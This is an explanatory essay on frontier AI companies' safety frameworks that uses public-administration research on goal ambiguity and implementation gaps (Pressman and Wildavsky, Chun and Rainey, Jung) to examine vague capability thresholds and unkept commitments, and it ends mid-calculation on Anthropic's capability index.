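# Goal ambiguity and the implementation gap in frontier AI safety frameworks

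## What safety frameworks promise and what it means not to implement them

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and addressing severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks mostly cover help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

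A safety framework is a set of promises, many of them loosely worded. Public-administration researchers call the room a stated goal leaves for different interpretations *goal ambiguity*, and the difference between what people committed to do and what they did the *implementation gap*. Goal ambiguity may cause the implementation gap, but testing this requires a clear idea of what the companies promised and what would count as not doing it.

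### From test result to halt

Most frameworks follow a chain of if-then steps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps in terms borrowed from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. The company works out how a model could contribute to serious harm and decides how much risk it will accept. It then picks a measurable sign of the risk, such as a score on a test of whether the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and sets a level on it, called the capability threshold. A model whose dangerous ability reaches that level should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt.

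These "if-then" commitments pair each threshold with a standard for the company's safeguards, such as how hard it should be to steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who holds them run the model) or how rarely an attacker should get past the model's refusals. When a model reaches the threshold, the safeguards have to meet that standard. If they cannot, the company stops development or deployment until they can.

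These commitments depend on thorough, well-timed tests. A weak test can understate what a model can do, so the model could cross a threshold unnoticed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three such policies by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that they include tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities, typically during training and before and after deployment.

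Companies have already carried out part of this chain. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The protections included tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. Being unable to rule out a danger is a lower bar for action than demonstrating it.

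### Voluntary promises, then laws

The earlier promises were broader and had no such chain. The September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight. Companies promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, to guard unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to provide ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and develop AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection. The list contains no capability thresholds and no clause on halting. The companies intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and researchers have since scored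 the companies against them.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which introduced risk thresholds. The UK government announced at the time that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Also in Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

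The company commitments, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), read like a specification for the chain. Signatories promise to assess risks across a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they chose those thresholds. They also promise to set out in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold. They will assign internal roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to meet these commitments.

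Two other clauses affect outsiders' ability to check on the signatories. One commits companies to being open with the public about implementation, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The other allows them to change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the change publicly and give reasons.

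The two sets of commitments do not cover the same models. In Seoul, the companies defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. The White House commitments apply to generative models that are more powerful overall than the company's own current best. They would therefore cover the strongest model yet from a company that trails its rivals, which the Seoul definition arguably excludes. They would not cover a slightly weaker version of a leading company's flagship released a month after it, however capable that version was.

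Since Seoul, lawmakers have started to refer to frameworks. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give the AI Office a framework meeting set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legally required. Even so, a regulator can now hold a company to a sentence that the company once wrote mainly for its own guidance.

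### The Oakland project

Political scientists were studying failures to carry out policy long before AI safety frameworks existed. In 1973 Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky published *Implementation*, a book about a project in Oakland, California, funded by the US Economic Development Administration (EDA). The plan was to build a hangar and a terminal and lease the terminal to a private company, which would expand and hire minority workers for permanent jobs. According to *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), the project had money, local people seemed supportive and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened in Oakland.

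Pressman and Wildavsky wrote that the reasons "were of a prosaic and everyday character." The participants had to keep to agreements after reaching them, and the project needed a series of approvals from many different people. Pressman and Wildavsky called this the complexity of joint action. O'Toole doubts their claim to have started a new field from nothing, since they passed over many earlier studies in public administration, but implementation researchers have cited the book ever since.

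The book's best-known argument is a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a programme needs 70 separate agreements, and each is 99% likely. The chance that all 70 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 70 times:

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

Although each step is almost certain to succeed, the programme as a whole has a slightly less than even chance of success. That chance falls sharply if the participants are less cooperative.

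| Chance of each agreement | All of 10 succeed | All of 30 succeed | All of 70 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 49% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.06% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that the agreements are independent, meaning that one participant's consent doesn't change the probability of the next participant's. Without that assumption, the overall chance of success could be anywhere from 30% to 99%, even though each agreement is 99% likely. It would be 99% if all 70 agreements always succeeded or failed together, and 30% if no two could fail at the same time, because the 1% risks would then add up to 70%.

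Programme managers can also improve the odds. If they bundle the 70 approvals into seven packages, each decided once with a 99% chance of approval, the overall chance of success rises to 93%. If they can try again once after each refusal, with the same odds, it rises above 99%. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the model and concluded that its "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, and that the probabilities have no empirical basis. The 49% therefore illustrates how small chances of failure accumulate across steps that are at least partly independent, but it is not a forecast for Oakland or any other programme.

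A promise to halt an AI model depends on such a chain. Someone has to run the tests in time, and the tests have to reveal what the model can do. Someone has to compare the result with the threshold and report it to a person with authority, who then has to act on it, perhaps a week before a launch. These links are not independent, because a rushed launch weakens all of them and a chief executive who wants the policy to work can strengthen them all.

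Later writers turned the Oakland puzzle into a general concept. *Local implementation of public health policies revealed by the COVID-19 crisis*, a study of French health policy, traces the term "implementation gap" to *Implementation*. *Public policies and health systems in Sahelian Africa* defines the gap as the disparity between policies as decided and what happens in practice. *They wanted to, but they just couldn't get there*, a study of Canadian pandemic policy, gives a broader definition by Ansell and colleagues, in which the gap is a significant difference between a policy's planned "outputs and outcomes" and the real ones.

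An output is what the organisation does, such as running a test and publishing the result, while an outcome is the effect in the world, such as fewer people harmed. A company could carry out every line of its framework and still release a dangerous model because, in an example from Stelling and colleagues, it had set its thresholds too high. The company would have faithfully implemented a bad framework. The implementation gap in the narrower sense, between what a company committed to do and what it did, concerns outputs, which outsiders may be able to check.

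### Four outcomes

Policies rarely fail or succeed completely, as the Canadian study also notes. People use "broken promise" to describe at least four situations involving AI commitments that have little in common.

Sometimes a company does not do what it promised. When Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six companies had not published the frameworks they had committed in Seoul to publish: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

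Other commitments are only partly carried out. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. At that point the four companies together had partly kept the pledge, but three of them had not kept it at all. Studies that count commitments can therefore reach different totals from studies that count companies, even when they use the same facts.

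A company may also keep a commitment without publishing evidence that it has. Under the White House commitments, companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might leak or steal model weights. A company would have good reason to publish nothing about even an excellent program, since the details would help the people it is trying to catch. The Seoul exception for disclosures that increase risk seems to fit this case well.

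Finally, a company can change a promise before it applies. In February 2026 Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. A promise to pause applies only once its condition is met, so a company that withdraws it before then never has to keep or break it. The Seoul commitments allow revisions if the company explains them. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with extensive public reasoning for this change, but they found no clear justification for some of the weaker wording in revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind.

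One of xAI's changes is harder to classify. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without specific thresholds. Whether xAI withdrew a promise after the time had come to keep it depends on whether the draft counts as a promise.

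### What silence in the public record means

Most outside research on AI commitments relies on what companies publish. Researchers can use this material to compare two versions of a framework, but not to tell whether a company ignored a commitment or carried it out in private, because neither leaves a public record.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all companies run an insider-threat programme, and that one in five of those companies mentions it publicly. Out of 100 companies, 10 announce a programme, 40 run one quietly and 50 have none. A researcher who relies on public documents and marks all 90 silent companies as failures is wrong about 40 of them, and cannot tell which 40. The error shrinks as companies disclose more, and it disappears where the promise was to publish. The six missing Seoul frameworks are therefore a firm finding, while silence about an insider-threat programme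 is weak evidence that a company has none.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study scores only the text of frameworks. It will therefore score a company too low if its internal practices are stronger than its documents suggest, and too high if it makes detailed promises but follows through poorly. As an example of poor follow-through, they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. They write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They defend scoring the documents at face value by arguing that companies ought to make these practices public anyway. That is a reasonable standard for judging how accountable a company is, but it doesn't establish what the company does in practice.

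The same blind spot could distort any test of whether vague promises go unfulfilled. A company that has promised something precise, such as a report on each major model, has something obvious to publish when it finishes, but one that has promised to "invest in" security has no obvious moment to announce that it has done so. Even if both companies kept their promises, the public record would show more success for the precise one. A researcher could then conclude that vagueness makes companies less likely to keep their promises, when the difference came partly from what they reported.

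## How researchers measured goal ambiguity in government

For decades, scholars of public administration argued that government agencies have vaguer goals than businesses and perform worse as a result. They reasoned that a business can judge its performance by profits and sales, while an agency has no such measure and answers to several political authorities. Few of these scholars measured goal ambiguity, and those who tried usually asked managers whether their organisation's goals were clear.

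*Consequences of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (Chun and Rainey, 2006) reports that such surveys found no difference between public and private managers in how clear they rated their goals. Scholars may have been wrong to claim that government goals are vaguer than those of businesses, or managers may be poor judges of their own goals. Someone who has worked with a vague goal for ten years may no longer notice how much interpretation it takes. Chun and Rainey doubted the surveys and turned to laws, regulations and planning documents instead. They studied only government agencies, so their work does not settle whether businesses have clearer goals.

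### Four kinds of leeway

In *Goal ambiguity in US Federal Agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) developed measures of four dimensions of goal ambiguity and applied them to 115 agencies. They defined goal ambiguity as the amount of "leeway for interpretation" in an organisation's goals (quoted in Lee's 2006 dissertation, *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*). Each dimension concerns leeway in a different task.

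| Dimension | Leeway in... | What Chun and Rainey measured | Relation to employees' ratings of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comprehension ambiguity | understanding, explaining and communicating the mission | How hard the mission statement is to read | Positive for two of four ratings |
| Directive ambiguity | turning the mission into instructions for specific actions | Pages of regulations the agency issued per page of law it administers | Negative for all four |
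| Evaluative ambiguity | judging progress toward the mission | Share of performance indicators that are subjective or count workload | Negative for all four |
| Priority ambiguity | deciding which of several goals comes first | Number of long-term goals and annual targets | Negative for one of four |

Chun and Rainey measured mission comprehension with the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and more long words. The index measures readability, but a readable mission can still be unclear. "Keep people safe" is easy to read, yet people could disagree about what it requires. The index was not significantly related to any of the agency characteristics they examined, and Lee left this dimension out.

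Chun and Rainey measured directive ambiguity by dividing an agency's pages of regulations by the pages of law it worked under, on the idea that a vague law leaves an agency more to fill in. An agency that issued 300 pages of regulations under 100 pages of law would score 3. They took this ratio from the political scientist Kenneth Meier, who had used it in 1980 to measure agencies' power. The ratio correlated only weakly (0.29) with another measure of vague direction, based on how detailed an agency's budget was.

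Chun and Rainey found lower ratios at agencies that faced competing demands from more interest groups. As Lee recounts, they suggested that administrators under such pressure may prefer to leave a vague law vague and so issue fewer regulations. If so, a low ratio can mean either that the law was clear or that administrators avoided clarifying it.

The measure of evaluative ambiguity is better supported. A 1993 law, the Government Performance and Results Act, required federal agencies to publish goals and report on their progress. Chun and Rainey took each agency's performance indicators from these documents and classified them as subjective or objective, and as measuring workload or results. The number of inspections carried out, for example, measures workload, while the number of workers injured measures results. When a second coder repeated the exercise for 20 agencies, the two sets of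 scores had a correlation of 0.91. Agencies with high evaluative ambiguity also tended to get poor marks for clarity from Congress's audit office (a correlation of 0.52 across 24 agencies).

Chun and Rainey measured priority ambiguity by counting goals. They put the number of long-term goals and the number of annual targets on a common scale and averaged the two. They reasoned that having more goals makes it harder to see which matters most, but the count ignores whether the agency ranked them. An agency with twelve goals ranked by importance would score as more ambiguous than one with two goals that conflict.

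In *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, Chun and Rainey (2005) used a 2000 survey of federal employees to test whether goal ambiguity was associated with worse performance. The employees' answers gave them ratings of managerial effectiveness, customer service, productivity and work quality. After adjusting for many other characteristics, they found that agencies with more directive or evaluative ambiguity had lower ratings on all four. Agencies with more priority ambiguity had lower ratings only for managerial effectiveness. Agencies with harder-to-read mission statements had higher ratings for managerial effectiveness and customer service, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

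Chun and Rainey scored goal ambiguity from documents instead of managers' perceptions, but they still relied on employees' perceptions to measure performance. Using separate sources helps because a pessimistic employee could not skew both measures. However, employees who cannot tell what their agency is trying to achieve may overlook its successes and rate it poorly.

### Political attention and other causes

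Whatever makes an agency's goals vague may also make its work harder. Chun and Rainey found more directive and evaluative ambiguity at agencies that dealt with more complex policy problems. Legislators who do not understand a problem cannot write detailed instructions for solving it, and an agency that does not know what causes the problem struggles to define success. Such an agency might perform badly even with clear goals.

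They also found more directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity in agencies that got more of their money from government budgets and less from fees and sales. This gives some support to the old argument that markets make goals clearer, although the study compared only federal agencies.

Lee measured how much attention each of the same 115 agencies received from Congress, the president and the media, and found that more attention from any of them was associated with more evaluative and priority ambiguity. In Lee's explanation for Congress, its many committees and members want different things and have no strong central authority to settle their differences, so an agency that hears from all of them accumulates goals. Its managers also learn to concentrate on following procedures, because they can demonstrate this immediately, while results may be uncertain, slow to arrive and controversial.

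If political pressure causes priority ambiguity, arrangements that shield an agency from that pressure should weaken the link between political attention and ambiguity. Lee tested four: a location outside the cabinet departments, a governing board, fixed terms for the agency's leaders, and legal requirements about who may hold those posts. All except location weakened the link for congressional attention, but none weakened it for presidential attention. These results fit Lee's account of Congress better than a general theory of political pressure. Causation could also run in the other direction, since an agency with many responsibilities gives Congress more reasons to pay attention to it.

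### Counting missing targets

Employee surveys were a weak measure of performance. Jung's 2009 dissertation, *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, supervised by Rainey, replaced them with agencies' own figures. Under President George W. Bush, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had begun grading federal programmes with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. The published assessments listed each programme's performance goals, targets and results. Jung used them to build three new measures of ambiguity.

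The simplest measure of goal ambiguity is the share of a programme's goals that have no concrete target. The Delta Regional Authority, which supports development in eight states, had a concrete target of processing grant applications in 30 days on average. A programme that funded Howard University listed the number of full-time students as a performance measure but gave "N/A" as the target.

Jung's time measure is the share of goals that a programme stated as both annual and long-term, without explaining the difference or giving intermediate steps. The Border Patrol, for example, listed "personnel deployed to border enforcement activity" under both headings. Readers could not tell whether the agency meant to reach the figure that year or over several years.

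The last measure is the share of indicators that count outputs rather than outcomes. For a job-training programme, the number of people who complete the course is an output, and the number who find work within a year is an outcome. Jung treated outputs as more ambiguous because they don't show whether the programme is achieving its purpose.

A second person independently coded 30 programmes and reached almost exactly the same scores on all three measures. Surprisingly, the measures were only weakly correlated with one another (−0.03 to −0.15 across 767 programmes), so a single score for "vagueness" would combine largely unrelated problems. A programme with many missing targets was no more likely to have confused timescales or to count outputs.

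### The results for 97 agencies

Jung then studied the agencies that ran the programmes. To measure performance, he divided each result by its target. One programme in the Department of Agriculture aimed for 90% accuracy in grading and certification and reached 88%, which gives an achievement rate of 97.8%. Jung then averaged the rates for each agency's programmes. The 97 agencies had a mean rate of 96.7%, with a range from 63% to 125%.

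Jung's regression estimated how achievement varied with each characteristic when the others were held constant. It covered the three ambiguity measures and 11 other variables, including staff numbers, budget, age and OMB's scores for management and planning. Greater ambiguity on each of the three measures was associated with lower achievement.

| Measure | Average across agencies | Standardised coefficient | Achievement rate for a 10-point rise in the measure | Significance level |
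|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals without a concrete target | 21.8% | −0.252 | 1.5 points lower | 1% |
| Goals stated as both annual and long-term | 12.4% | −0.190 | 1.1 points lower | 10% |
| Indicators that count outputs | 27.3% | −0.186 | 1.3 points lower | 5% |

The figure of 1.5 points comes from the unstandardised coefficient for missing targets, −0.152. If the share of goals without a target rises by 10 percentage points, or 0.10, the expected change in the achievement rate is

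0.10 × (−0.152) = −0.0152

or about 1.5 percentage points. Compare two agencies that are alike in every other respect in the model. One has no target for 20% of its goals, the other for 30%. If the first achieves 97% of its targets on average, the model predicts about 95.5% for the second. The standard error is 0.058, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 to 2.7 points.

Standardised coefficients put variables with different units on the same scale. A typical difference between agencies (one standard deviation) is 20 percentage points for missing targets and 12 points for achievement. The coefficient of −0.252 means that an agency one standard deviation higher on missing targets is, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on achievement, or 3 points. This relationship is similar in size to those Jung found for staff numbers (0.267), the number of programmes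 an agency runs (−0.257) and independence from a cabinet department (0.255).

All 14 variables together explain about a third of the variation between agencies (adjusted R-squared 0.344), and ambiguity accounts for only part of that. The share of missing targets alone has a correlation of −0.354 with achievement, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation.

The other two results are weaker. The time measure is significant only at the 10% level, which many researchers would not accept. The output measure has no significant correlation with achievement on its own (−0.152) and becomes significant only after Jung adjusts for the other variables. That result therefore depends more on which variables Jung adjusts for.

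### What else could explain the results

An agency can inflate its achievement rate, Jung's measure of performance, by choosing easy targets. The grading programme that reached 88% accuracy would have scored 110% if its target had been 80%. OMB told agencies to set ambitious targets and had to approve their measures, but it knew less about each programme than the people who ran it. If agencies that set targets for everything also tend to set easy ones, the regression overstates the benefit of having targets.

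The bias could also run the other way. A goal without a target has no achievement rate, because there is nothing to divide the result by. The averages suggest that Jung left such goals out. If he had counted them as zero, agencies would have needed to beat their remaining targets by roughly 24% to reach a mean of 96.7%. If agencies left their hardest goals without targets, they would look better than they were, and the true relationship would be stronger than the one Jung found.

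Because those goals are left out, the regression compares agencies only on the goals that had targets. Agencies with many missing targets did somewhat worse on their other goals, but it is hard to see how a missing target for one goal could directly cause a shortfall on another. Missing targets may instead be a symptom of something that affects the whole agency, such as weak management or an intractable problem. Agencies with lower scores for planning and management did tend to have more missing targets (correlations of −0.35 and −0.22). Jung adjusted for both scores, but they are rough measures, so the adjustment removes only part of the difference. The model also includes no measure of political attention or problem complexity, although the earlier work had linked both to ambiguity.

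Causation could even run backwards, if agencies decline to set targets they expect to miss. Jung's ambiguity scores and achievement rates come from the same two years of assessments, so their timing does not rule this out.

People also disputed the assessments themselves. OMB Watch, a nonprofit that monitored them, argued that it was hard to tell whether they measured programmes accurately, consistently and neutrally. The political scientist David Lewis found uneven standards and differences in examiners' expertise, but still judged the scores useful for comparing programmes. Defenders pointed to the examiners' training and 92-page guide, and to a consistency check on a tenth of the assessments.

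These disputes matter most for another of Jung's analyses, which covers 767 programmes and uses OMB's own scores to measure performance. OMB scored each programme on design, planning, management and results, and gave it an overall score. Of the 15 pairings between these five scores and the three kinds of ambiguity, 13 showed a significant negative relationship. However, OMB's questionnaire included questions on whether a programme had "ambitious targets and timeframes for its long-term measures" and whether those measures focused on outcomes. Programmes without targets lost points, so part of the relationship is true by definition. The achievement rates for the 97 agencies avoid this problem, so they are better evidence despite the smaller sample.

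Psychological research on goal-setting gives some independent reason to think that clear goals help. Jung reviews studies in which people with specific, difficult goals performed better than people told to do their best. But difficulty matters as much as precision in that research, and neither of Jung's data sets measures how difficult the targets were. Jung concludes cautiously that suitable efforts to clarify goals can help but are no "panacea", and that some programmes should avoid specifying their goals too early.

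Jung compared missing targets with an outside review of performance reports from 24 large agencies and found that agencies with more missing targets reported results for a much smaller share of their measures. The correlation of −0.81 was one of the strongest in the dissertation. Jung used it to check that the measure of missing targets was valid, but it also supports the concern that vague commitments leave less of a public record.

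### Later studies

Researchers have since related the same kinds of measures to other outcomes. *Organizational goal characteristics and public duty motivation in U.S. federal agencies* (Jung and Rainey, 2011) found that employees of agencies with more ambiguous goals were less likely to say that a sense of public duty motivated them to do a good job. *The Effects of Goal Ambiguity on Bureaucratic Culture in Public Organizations*, a Korean-language paper by Chun, analysed answers from 25,814 public officials. Directive, evaluative and priority ambiguity were all associated with more perceived red tape, and directive and priority ambiguity were also associated with a stronger sense that decisions were centralised.

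These results suggest that ambiguity might damage performance by discouraging staff or adding rules, but the studies did not test the link with performance again. Jung returned to that question in *Extending the theory of goal ambiguity to programs*, using the same OMB assessments. Rainey and Jung drew this research together in *A conceptual framework for analysis of goal ambiguity in public organizations* (2015), which sets out propositions about the causes and effects of ambiguity for others to test. A small group of authors, working largely with two sets of federal documents, produced most of these findings. The studies agree, but because they share data and methods, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent replications would be.

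More measurement may not always help. *Exploring performance paradox in public organizations*, a study of 47 Korean agencies, notes scholars' argument that numerical indicators can have unintended consequences that outweigh their benefits. An agency that distorts its figures to meet a precise target would do well on Jung's measure of achievement.

### From federal agencies to AI companies

The finding about missing targets is the easiest to apply to frontier AI safety frameworks. A promise to halt if a model becomes too dangerous, with no stated level of danger, resembles a goal with "N/A" for its target. The comparison is still loose, because Jung related the share of an agency's goals without targets to its average achievement and did not show that the vague goals were the ones that went unmet. Most of the goals also concerned routine annual work, such as processing applications, while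 a promise to halt applies only in a situation that may never arise.

Jung's output measure fits AI safety badly because it counts outputs as ambiguous and outcomes as clear, while in AI safety the outputs are usually easier to check. A promise to publish a model card with every release would count as ambiguous, although anyone can see whether the company has published one. A pledge to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse would count as clear because it concerns an outcome, although nobody knows how to verify it. Chun and Rainey define evaluative ambiguity as the room for interpretation in judging whether a goal has been met, and this definition applies to AI safety much better than either way of measuring it.

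The definition of directive ambiguity also applies to AI companies better than the measure does. Companies have internal procedures that serve the same purpose as an agency's regulations, but outsiders rarely see them and cannot count their pages. Priority ambiguity is a problem for an AI company with just two goals if one is to release a model quickly and the other is to test it thoroughly, and counting goals would miss that conflict.

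The time measure counts a goal as ambiguous if the programme listed it as both annual and long-term, not if it lacks a deadline. Jung's own checks suggest that the measure has as much to do with priorities as with time, because where it was high, employees were less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's "goals and priorities". The coefficient of −0.190, the least certain of the three, is therefore not evidence that AI companies neglect commitments without deadlines.

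Neither Chun and Rainey nor Jung recorded whether a named person or body was responsible for a goal, so any claim that commitments without an owner go unfulfilled needs separate evidence. The closest idea to ownership in the literature Jung reviews is ambiguity of means, which the political scientist Richard Matland wrote about in 1995. One form of it arises when several organisations must carry out a policy and each one's role is uncertain. Psychologists have studied a similar uncertainty in individual jobs, which they call role ambiguity.

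## Unclear thresholds

Whether a model has reached a capability threshold in a frontier AI safety framework can be unclear, even though the threshold appears to be a simple yes-or-no test. Evaluative ambiguity can enter when a company names the harm it wants to prevent, when it chooses an ability to treat as a sign of that harm, and when it decides what evidence would establish whether a model has that ability.

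Suppose a company wants to keep its model from contributing to a "severe" biological attack. "Severe" could mean ten deaths or ten million. The company could treat the model's ability to help a novice follow a published recipe as the warning sign, or wait until the model can design a new pathogen. The evidence could come from a multiple-choice test, or from a trial in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model. Two companies that agree on the harm and the warning sign could still reach opposite verdicts on the same model because they rely on different evidence.

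### Harms and warning signs

Some companies quantify the harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, according to Stelling and colleagues. For misuse, xAI uses more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would meet xAI's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" in its "plain meaning", giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new biological and chemical weapons, it specifies consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "severe" from "significant" harm but gives no figures. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. Google requires a safety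 case, meaning a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable, for models that reach the upper tier but not for those that reach only the lower one. This requirement therefore depends on the boundary between two undefined terms.

A figure for deaths is only part of a risk tolerance, because it leaves out the probability of disaster the company would accept. Two companies could both use OpenAI's definition of severe harm as written and still accept very different levels of risk. For an attack that would kill 5,000 people, a company that accepts a 1-in-100 chance each year accepts 50 expected deaths a year, while one that accepts a 1-in-a-million chance accepts 0.005.

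The thresholds are open to interpretation. Anthropic's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, but it does not define how much help is significant. Google's equivalent covers models that give actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To judge whether a model meets this threshold, Google has to estimate the likelihood and size of attacks that have not happened, so the judgement is as uncertain as the estimate.

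### Three thresholds for AI research

All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. They worry that such a system could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone can prepare safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* promises "thresholds we can measure". Its last revision, in April 2025, kept two risk levels, High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

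| Framework | Version and date | Threshold for AI research | Required speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research | 2 times |
| OpenAI | 2, 15 April 2025 | Critical: one model generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | 5 times |
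| Google | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | AI use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | No figure |

If AI tripled a company's pace of progress, the company would have crossed Anthropic's threshold but fallen short of the speed-up specified in OpenAI's. Nobody outside Google could tell whether it had crossed Google's. Google also has a higher threshold, for models that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a comparable cost. This threshold is clearer but describes a much later stage.

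OpenAI's figure is exact, but its unit is loose. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, and a company decides for itself what to release and what to call it. Anthropic takes more care over the unit. It explains that doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and 3 times the efficiency:

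3 × 3 = 9 times the effective computing power in one year

9 × 9 = 81 times in two years

At twice the normal pace, a ninefold yearly increase would become an 81-fold one, not an 18-fold one, because the gains multiply. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

A speed-up is a late warning sign because a company can measure it only after using the AI that caused it. Anthropic's wording allows for this by counting a doubling that the company either observes or expects. The warning can then come earlier, but the company's forecast becomes part of the evidence.

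### Scores for 12 frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 25% for a partial answer with sparse details and 100% for an exemplary one. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all 780 scores.

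Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%. These percentages are relative to a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, so they don't measure how close a company is to being safe.

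Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%. No company combined the severity of a harm with its probability or explained how it set the level of risk it would accept. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get past a model's refusals.

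Copying competitors would help companies less with these problems than with others. Combining the companies' best answers gives a score of only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the category that covers thresholds, compared with 75% for governance. This suggests that thresholds are vague partly because of a technical problem that no company has solved, and not only because some companies make less effort than others.

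The study scores companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, which affects the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, whose ratings cover more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

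The scores also depend on who assigned them. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained. This makes the scoring more consistent, but it doesn't show how closely an independent reader would have agreed, which Chun and Rainey tested with a second coder. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Anthropic and Google have both replaced the versions of their frameworks that the study scored.

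### How Anthropic decided that it had crossed a threshold

Anthropic's use of its AI research threshold in 2026 is a good example of how much judgement a number can require. The threshold depends on the rate of progress, so Anthropic first needs a measure of how capable its models are. It uses an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The index relies on item response theory, a method that, as the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, places models and tests on the same scale. In a standard form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is

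1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Anthropic can therefore compare two models that have not taken exactly the same tests.

Anthropic then fitted a straight line through the scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 5.8 points above the line. At the usual pace, those extra points would have taken

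5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years

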